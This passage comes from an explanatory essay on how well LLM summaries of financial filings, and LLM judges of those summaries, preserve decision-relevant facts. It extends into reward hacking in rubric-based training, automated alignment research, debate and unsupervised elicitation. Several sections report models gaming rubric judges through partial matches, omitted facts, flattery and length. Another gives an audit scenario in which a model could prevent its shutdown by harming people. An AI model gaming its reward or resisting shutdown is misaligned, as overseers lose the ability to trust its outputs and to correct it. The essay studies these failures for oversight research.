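The study tested several ways of reducing flips, all with the same limit of 20 bullet points.

| Method | Flips, management's discussions | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the full document | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarise in parts and join the results | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Merge two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
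| Instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Agent picks the better of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The instructions to keep context are the selection rules that ask for comparisons, caveats and explanations beside each number. They reduced flips by about ten percentage points for management's discussions, with very little downside. For earnings calls, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

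The prompt with these rules also specified that a reader would make a bear, neutral or bull judgement from the bullet points alone, and that the summary should preserve the direction of that decision. The plain prompt was only a request for the most material facts. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from including the reader's purpose, which is missing from "summarise this filing faithfully".

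In the last method, two models each write a summary with these instructions. An agent searches the source wherever the summaries disagree and selects the one that overstates less or, if they overstate about equally, the one that covers more. The researchers did not let the agent edit the summaries because its edits tended to remove context in early trials. The agent's choice produced slightly fewer flips than the instructions alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the best method left almost three times as many flips as rereading.

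Allowing longer summaries did not solve the problem either. In a smaller test with 150 documents, plain summaries of up to 40 bullet points still flipped far more decisions than rereading did. Decisions also depended on the summarising model, agreeing only about 75% of the time when two models summarised the same document.

The researchers also tried the agent method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns for institutional investors. They measured how well its forecasts matched the next quarter's actual ranking of returns. Summaries selected by the agent improved this measure by 23.8% over plain summaries and by 8.3% over the full documents. The researchers ran this case study themselves, do not name the product, and report only relative changes over three quarters, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts were. The 8.3% gain over full documents suggests that the decision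 from the full document is not always the best one, which weakens the case for treating every flip as a loss.

### Why judges overlook gaps

Missing context would do less harm if an LLM judge could detect it. The most detailed test comes from medicine, where AI scribe software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The transcript of the consultation is like the filing, and the note is like the summary.

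Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes that differ in one respect. One note in each pair includes every fact on a list taken from the transcript. The other note omits one of these facts, such as an antibiotic allergy, in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered statement in the remaining 202. A judge read the transcript and each note, and the researchers measured how often it gave the flawed note the lower score, counting a tie as half. Guessing would produce a result of 0.50.

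They tested eight versions of the judge, varying what it had to check, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice, a judge is given one note without a complete version to compare it with. The version of the judge that detected the most omissions this way flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. The instruction to look for missing information had mainly made the judge more likely to flag any note. Rewording the prompt and using software to search for a better one had similar results. When detections rose, false alarms usually rose too.

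The main tests used one family of models, and the judges could not reason before answering. When one judge was allowed to reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, which is still poor. Two versions based on another company's model scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on added or altered statements. That model did detect about a fifth of omissions with few false alarms, so the weakness varies between models.

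The proposed explanation is that the judge can compare an invented examination in the note with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no text to check. The question "Is anything missing?" gives the judge no particular fact to look for.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness in a much simpler task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code, gave models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%. When they instead inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems and asked three models to find them, all three scored about 99.5%. On missing lines of poetry, the same models scored roughly 73%, 33% and 30%. They tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing.

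Fu and colleagues think the cause may lie in attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A deleted line leaves no text to attend to. When they put a marker at each gap, performance improved by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A judge of summaries can't use such markers, because placing them requires knowing where the gaps are.

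The models in that test date from early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. A conventional line-by-line comparison program would also find every missing line, but it would be no use for a summary, which leaves out almost all of the filing on purpose. The judge has to find the few omissions that matter among thousands.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed draft messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the factual errors, so they missed omissions about as often as errors.

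### Turning a gap into a question

The remedy that worked best for Fox and colleagues was to replace the open question with many specific ones:

1. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note.
2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
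4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version, in which a single prompt has the model list the facts and check them in one answer, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. Of the eight original judges, the best one with a tolerable number of false alarms flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The remedy is a large improvement, but even the cheaper version, which caught more omissions, still misses nearly two thirds of the notes that have one.

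Judging each fact separately helped more than supplying the list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it reached 0.79. How the system combines the verdicts also matters. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. At the same false alarm rate, a threshold on this percentage detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%. A bank that required a summary to cover 90% of the listed facts could therefore pass one that omits the customer.

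Partial omissions were harder to detect. The single-prompt version caught 53% of cases in which the fact had disappeared completely, 28% in which a fragment remained, and 7% in which the note still stated the fact somewhere else. An example of a fragment is "A major customer's contract runs until March", which doesn't say that the customer has not renewed.

The four-step procedure was also poor at finding false statements, because adding a false sentence to a note doesn't remove any of the listed facts. It scored 0.66 on added and altered content, worse than all eight ordinary judges. A bank would need to run it alongside a check of the summary's claims.

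Both versions did less well on notes from commercial scribes. The four-step procedure flagged 52% of the notes with a known omission but also 22% of those in which an earlier review had found no fault. The single prompt flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than the constructed ones, and the earlier review may have missed some omissions, so some of the warnings about notes with no known fault may have been correct. But the thresholds from the benchmark clearly did not transfer to real notes. Filing summaries differ from medical notes even more than real notes differ from constructed ones. A medical note should record most of what matters in a consultation that lasts minutes, while a summary may have only one paragraph to cover a filing of about 100 pages.

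Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI outputs, and the study includes a judge that Composo uses in production. The company could benefit from a finding that ordinary judges need replacing, though the study also reports the weaknesses of its own remedy. A physician who co-wrote the study reviewed ten notes on which the four-step procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician agreed with the procedure every time, without knowing which method had produced which verdict.

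### How small error rates add up

As with numbers in the wrong place, the chance that a text contains at least one false claim grows with the number of claims. If each of n claims has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim in a 40-claim summary independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the summary has a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33).

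*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with real documents. Guan and colleagues cite the study as one reason for building FinVerify. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos on 30 public companies over 12 quarters, using only each company's official documents. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents. It counted a claim as refuted only if matching evidence contradicted it, not if it simply found no support. The last column below applies the formula to each agent's average number of claims and error rate.

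| Model behind the agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with at least one refuted claim | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 47% |

Fewer than 2% of claims were wrong, but about four memos in ten contained at least one wrong claim. The formula overestimates this share in every case because errors tend to cluster in the same memos. The clustering is most noticeable for GPT-5.5, which had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of affected memos. Its affected memos contained three refuted claims on average, and 25 of them contained six or more. A bank that wanted as many error-free memos as possible would therefore rank GPT-5.5 first, despite its error rate per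 claim.

A third of GPT-5.5's refuted claims were false statements about what a company had left out. In a memo on Home Depot, for example, the agent reported comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. The agent had failed to find the figure and reported it as missing from the source. A reader would then have no reason to look for it, so this kind of error may be worse than omitting the figure.

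These figures don't reflect how serious each error is, and a refuted claim may be trivial. People who reviewed 200 refuted claims agreed with the software on 188, so a few memos probably had no real error. The software may also have missed errors. Luo and colleagues describe a manual check of the claims the software marked as verified, but their paper still has blank placeholders where the results should be.

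Comparing summaries only by their number of false statements can slightly favour a misleading one. By the formula, at a 1% error rate, the three claims in the invented summary have about a 3% chance of containing an error. A longer version that avoided misleading readers by including the settlement and the customer might have eight claims and about an 8% chance.

Checks against a list of facts have the same problem with false alarms. If a model wrongly reports 1% of facts as missing, and its mistakes are independent, a complete summary checked against 40 facts has a 33% chance of a false alarm. Counting only the critical facts reduces this risk because there are fewer of them, but somebody has to decide which facts are critical.

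### Is the customer contract on the list?

Suppose a bank applies the four-step procedure to the invented filing. If the list contains the critical fact "a customer with 31% of revenue has not renewed a contract that ends in March", a model can easily detect that the summary doesn't mention it. The system can then show the credit officer the missing fact and the passage that supports it. An ordinary judge asked whether anything was missing could easily have passed the summary.

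This works only if an earlier step picked out the contract from hundreds of other facts. Listing the facts is probably the easier part. In consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote themselves, their method recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed. Judging the importance of each fact is harder, especially because a filing may spread the relevant information over several pages. One customer's 31% share of revenue might appear in a note to the accounts, the March end date of a supply agreement in another section, and the continuing renewal talks in a third. A model that grades these facts one at a time could reasonably call each "supporting". Together they are critical, but only to a reader who cares what happens after March.

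The medical study shows how uncertain such grades can be. Two models graded the importance of the same details without a common standard, and their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). Agreement was higher (kappa 0.66) when two models used a written rubric, but that test used a different pair of models and different facts, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase. An independent clinician who applied the rubric gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases and was one grade away in the other three, which suggests that people can also use it consistently.

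A rubric makes graders more consistent by settling some questions in advance, but its author still has to answer them correctly. If the bank's rubric defined a critical fact as one that has already reduced revenue, two models could agree perfectly that the unrenewed contract is not critical, and the summary would pass. A definition such as "anything that could prevent repayment of the loan" would include the contract, if the grader can estimate how losing the customer would affect the company's earnings. Agreement can also be lower when the checking system assigns the grades. A physician re-examined ten facts whose absence had led the four-step procedure to flag a note. All ten were medically relevant, but the physician at first graded only one as critical, then raised that to six after reconsidering with more context.

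The bank could try to avoid the choice by checking more facts. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to supporting facts, it detected 59% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 36% of the complete ones. Another method checked about 62 facts per consultation without grading them, and flagged almost every note. The problem would be worse for filings. If a summary has room for four facts and the list contains 200, every summary will lack at least 196. The bank would need a ranked list to tell whether the missing contract matters more than something the summary includes.

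Even so, a credit officer could read 20 proposed facts in a minute, move the contract to the top and delete an item about a new office. The bank could then use the corrected list to check every summary of that filing, whichever model wrote it. But if the model had left the contract off the list, the officer would see 20 sensible facts and, like someone reading the invented summary, would have to read the filing to notice the gap.

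## What happens when such judgements train and oversee AI?

When a bank uses an LLM judge to screen finished summaries, the verdicts don't change the model that wrote the summaries. Developers also use such judges in training, where each verdict changes the model slightly. Training then makes the errors that the judge catches rarer, but the errors it misses remain and can become more common if they help a summary pass.

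### From filter to reward

Even a judge used only as a filter changes the mix of errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 summaries contain a wrong figure and another 10 omit something important. If the judge catches 90% of the wrong figures but only 10% of the omissions, one summary with a wrong figure and nine with omissions get through. Omissions rise from half of the flaws to 90%.

Training repeats this selection many times. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program or another model gives each answer a score, called the reward, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Wei argues that anyone who can verify solutions to a task can also build a training environment for it, since developers have optimised virtually anything they could measure. But the model learns whatever raises its reward, including ways to exploit the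 verifier's mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's reward rises without a matching improvement in its work.

Suppose the reward for a summary is the share of its claims that the filing supports. The invented summary scores 100%. A fuller summary with eight claims, including the settlement and the customer, scores 87.5% if the judge wrongly rejects one of them. If this happens to one in five of the fuller summaries, they average 97.5%, so the model gets a slightly higher average reward by leaving the customer out.

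A small difference can matter a great deal in training. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others written for the same request:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In a group of two, scores of 100% and 87.5% give advantages of +1 and −1, exactly as scores of 100% and 0% would.

A developer could instead reward the number of supported claims. The model would then earn more reward by adding true sentences about the company's headquarters, auditor and number of employees. Under a word limit, these could easily displace the mention of the unrenewed contract.

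*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found both problems in practice. Training a model only for factual precision raised its precision by 24.7 percentage points, but its answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. In another version, the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant, and the win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept almost all of the gain in precision. When the researchers gave more weight to detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original, and the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

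The relevance reward worked, but it requires a judgement about what is relevant, which counting supported claims did not require. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared before training, along with rewards for general quality and a penalty for length. A similar checklist for a filing could be used to penalise summaries that omit the customer, if the customer is on it.

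### Rubrics as rewards

Many developers now use a rubric as the reward for tasks without a checkable answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual method. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. A judge decides whether each criterion holds, and the reward is

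R = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

with negative weights counted as positive numbers. A bank's rubric for summaries might contain four criteria:

- Every figure matches the filing (weight 3).
- The summary names any large one-time item and gives its size (weight 2).
- The summary says whether any customer with more than 10% of revenue has yet to renew (weight 2).
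- The summary contains promotional language (weight −1).

The invented summary meets the first criterion and avoids the last, so it scores (3 + 1) / 8, or 50%. A summary that also properly covers the settlement and the customer scores 100%. The better summary therefore gets the higher reward, as long as the judge applies the criteria correctly.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested what happens when it does not. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using as the judge either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but had no influence on the training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

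| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, most of the newly earned credit was undeserved. Before training, this judge had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Agreement on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of how a judge will perform once a model has trained against it.

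The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, as a summary would if it named the settlement without its size. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. A judge would make this mistake if it read "A major customer's contract runs until March" as a disclosure that the customer has not renewed. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

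*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the ways models exploit judges. It builds known biases into a judge so that researchers can study how a model comes to exploit them and test detection methods.

### When the scores diverge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked how two judges' grades diverged during training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, costs about 20 times as much, so developers rarely use such a judge to grade every answer in training.

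On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone would not make its scores fall while the other judge's rose.

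The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot rely on a trick that satisfies one particular criterion. This requires no extra calls to the judge. For the largest model tested, leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy.

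Stopping training earlier would avoid some of the damage, but the training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful signal in how likely the model was, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it wrote with the rubric in its prompt. This measure followed the panel's score closely in all four main runs, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it levelled off or reversed partway through training, roughly when the panel's score did.

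A stronger judge does not fix a poor rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

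Mahmoud and colleagues think the contents of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check its accuracy or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing the ways it could be bloated, irrelevant or subtly false. The evidence is correlational and comes from one training run per set-up, and the panel could share the training judge's blind spots.

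A bank's list of required facts would have a similar imbalance. A reward for accuracy alone encourages a model to omit the customer, while a reward for coverage encourages it to write forty sentences and mention the customer only in the last. A strict word limit prevents such a long summary, but somebody then has to weight the facts to determine which ones are included.

### The argument about automated research

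AI developers hope to use models for alignment research, which is harder than summarising and aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on models for this research could go badly wrong even if the models are not trying to sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps to assess whether the next is safe to release. The overall safety assessment is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect tests, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal. Bowkis and colleagues class the assessment as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

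Human researchers make errors on such tasks too. The institute's researchers give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent may make errors that no person would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, it might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
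- **Correlation.** Agents with the same weights, data and training are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents may produce far more studies than people can review, with more hidden connections between them.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** People may be unable to evaluate the reasoning behind a solution for very advanced AI.

The rubric experiments measured optimisation pressure, with people in place of the judge. They support this part of the argument, but the other parts rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

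The paper also describes a failure that can occur even when every study is sound. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the probability is at least 10%, however many similar studies researchers add. Some shared assumptions, such as the use of the same technique, are easy to find, but others may be unknown.

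Scientists normally correct such errors when later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research may lack this protection, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

### How much of this applies to filings?

A model trained on reviewers' approval will tend to omit things from filing summaries that reviewers don't notice are missing. If a bank's 20 analysts summarise 200 companies' filings, they will probably overlook different things, but one model that regularly leaves out unrenewed contracts could do so for all 200, and the bank could make many bad loans for the same reason. Cheap summaries also make it tempting to read more of them and check each one less.

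Arguments that humans can't understand are much less of a concern, because a credit officer who sees the passage about the customer will understand at once why it matters.

Observable events also follow a filing, an advantage that alignment research may lack. In the invented example, the contract ends in March, and a later filing will probably show what happened to revenue. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this distinction. Developers could train a financial agent on the value of a virtual trading account, then of a real one, and even of a company. Each stage gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but a mistake is rarely catastrophic. For alignment, the direct test would be to release a misaligned and extremely capable system and observe the harm.

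A bank could use these later events to test its summaries. After a year, an analyst could identify which facts in the old filing explained what happened to the company and count how many of them the summary contained. This could reveal kinds of omission that nobody had thought to look for when the bank first checked the summary.

Outcomes are a poor substitute for judgement in other ways. They arrive late, since a borrower may default in the third year of a loan, and they depend on many things that no summary could contain. The bank also learns little about whether the loans it refused would have been repaid. If the customer renews, the summary that omitted the risk will seem adequate, even though a lender needed to know about it. A model rewarded for good outcomes might also learn to steer readers towards decisions that usually turn out well, instead of reporting what the filing contains.

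### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), where he argued that the alignment problem "increasingly looks solvable".

Leike's main evidence is automated auditing. One model puts the model under test in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown it could prevent by harming people, and a separate LLM judge grades its behaviour. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved considerably between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Fairly simple changes to the training data reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost zero. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available, and says other evidence agrees with it, including fixed tests and users' impressions.

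He also accepts many of Bowkis and colleagues' concerns. He writes that current models are an easy case because people can still read and understand their outputs. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and doesn't really know why. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve reasoning don't help.

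Leike thinks automated research can advance anyway. People only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Progress in many areas of this research is already measurable. In others, researchers could write a rubric, train a model against it and revise the rubric until it is hard to exploit. If models lack good judgement about which ideas to pursue, they could try many and repeat the most interesting experiments.

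The rubric experiments suggest that rubrics must be revised repeatedly, since fixed ones soon stopped being a good guide to quality. Each revision requires somebody to notice that scores and quality have diverged. Mahmoud and colleagues could notice this because they had stronger models to compare with the training judge. Developers training the strongest model available have no stronger model to use as a judge.

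### The replies

A commenter on Leike's essay accepts that AI will speed up alignment research but objects that the errors will be correlated. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and a field that relies on a few related models could lose this protection. The commenter adds that judgement is not confined to a few identifiable tasks. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to report, so nobody can check every judgement separately.

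In response, Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, which would let them notice such errors and adjust the instructions. He also thinks most of the small judgements don't matter much. The bank could make the same argument about summaries, since most choices of wording are harmless. But leaving out the customer is also a small choice, and someone has to read the filing to find out that it matters.

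Others have questioned what the measured improvement shows, because developers can keep training against whatever misbehaviour they detect, and a model may come to look aligned whether or not the underlying problem is gone. The same concern applies to a summary judge, although Leike's additional sources of evidence make it less likely that one flawed test explains the whole trend. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but finds the improvement too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability.

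Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Leike's warning that a solvable problem is not yet solved. It also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an earlier essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, considers most current models fairly well aligned. The disagreement is therefore less about today's models than about whether the same methods will work when people can no longer evaluate the results.

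### Is judging easier than producing?

Hopes for overseeing AI often rest on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it, which would let a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one. *LLM verification* (2025) suggests that language models may be better at refereeing research papers than at writing them. It says that properties judged by human standards take little effort to verify, while properties that depend on facts about the world take much more. For example, a model can probably judge whether a summary is clear, but whether a customer will leave depends on facts about the world.

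*my ai model delta compared to christiano*, a response to the more optimistic views of alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example of an AI output that is hard to check. Suppose an AI provides a proof that a certain fridge is the best choice for the author's long-term values. The author could not verify the proof because they do not understand those values well enough to tell whether it describes them correctly. A lender who cannot state what a summary is for would have the same difficulty checking a proof that the summary is faithful.

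The example shows that a proof does not help someone who can't recognise a correct premise. But a credit officer who sees the passage about the contract will usually recognise that it matters, so the hard part of judging the invented summary is finding that passage.

### Splitting the task and debating it

Proposals for scalable oversight are meant to give the judge easier questions. One proposal is to divide a task into parts that people can check. A bank could ask separately whether growth would continue without one-time items, which customers might leave, and how close the company is to breaching its covenant.

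In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides. One model could argue that the invented summary is faithful, and the other could quote the passage about the customer in response. The judge would need to read only that passage instead of 100 pages. Debate seems well suited to catching omissions. Judges miss facts when they look for gaps in general but do better when asked about a particular fact, and the opposing model has an incentive to find one. Debate would fail if neither model noticed the contract, or if the judge preferred a confident argument that the risk was trivial.

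Bowkis and colleagues identify two limits of these methods. Some of the smaller questions still require judgement, such as how important the contract is to a lender. They also think splitting a question is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but leave open how often this is true of alignment research.

The other difficulty is combining the answers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the customer leaves and a 20% chance that the company breaches its covenant. Multiplying them gives a 6% chance of both. But if the company would breach its covenant only after losing the customer, the chance of both is 20%. Existing methods mostly assume the parts combine simply, as the steps of a deductive argument do. An analyst can usually see the connection between two facts about one company, but the dependencies among hundreds of research results would be much harder to trace.

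The institute's researchers also suggest a test similar to measuring decision flips. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new outputs, and a second agent would read only those outputs and try to predict the original research's conclusions. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed version. A bank could similarly score a summary by how well a reader who sees only the summary answers questions about the filing, though somebody would still have to choose the questions.

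### Learning from tasks that can be checked

Developers could also train a model on tasks with reliable answers and hope that it performs well on tasks without them, which is known as easy-to-hard generalisation. For example, they might train it on figures that a program can compare with XBRL tags, hoping that it also becomes more careful about omissions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm an improvement on the harder task without a way to evaluate that task. They don't regard models' skill at writing as evidence of this generalisation, because people can judge writing fairly well and have trained models on it directly.

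Unsupervised elicitation uses no correct answers. It tries to draw out what a model already represents as true, for example by finding a pattern in its internal activity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Both approaches have worked well on standard tests.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the standard tests are too easy, and they construct harder ones around three challenges.

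These methods can pick up on a feature more noticeable than truth. The researchers took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Nearly every method sorted political statements by their political leaning, even when prompted to identify the factually correct ones.

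Real training sets may contain very few failures. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, most methods had trouble telling safe commands from malicious ones. Each method's score was how often it ranked a safe example above a malicious one, so guessing would give 0.50. Only easy-to-hard generalisation exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with a large model, but it scored 0.67 with a smaller one.

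In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary published in March, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report testing unsupervised elicitation methods on a mix of mathematics problems and political value judgements. The value judgements have no definite answer, so a good method should be uncertain about them. The methods were about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics, and one method classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

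Combining the two approaches, or pooling many predictors, sometimes helped, but no technique worked reliably on all three challenges. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, and did not let them reason before answering. They also left out several related methods, so they don't show that the approach cannot work.

All three challenges could arise with filing summaries. A model may detect management's optimism more easily than it detects whether a summary is complete. Serious omissions may be rare in the training examples. There may be no definite answer to whether a summary should mention a $20 million settlement until the bank specifies who the summary is for.

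Canavan and colleagues worry most that such methods could fail without anyone noticing when no correct answers exist to test them against. A bank can reduce this risk by having analysts read a few hundred filings in full and mark what each summary left out. Developers researching oversight methods can run this kind of test only on tasks that experts can already judge, and would have to assume that the results carry over to tasks that experts can't.
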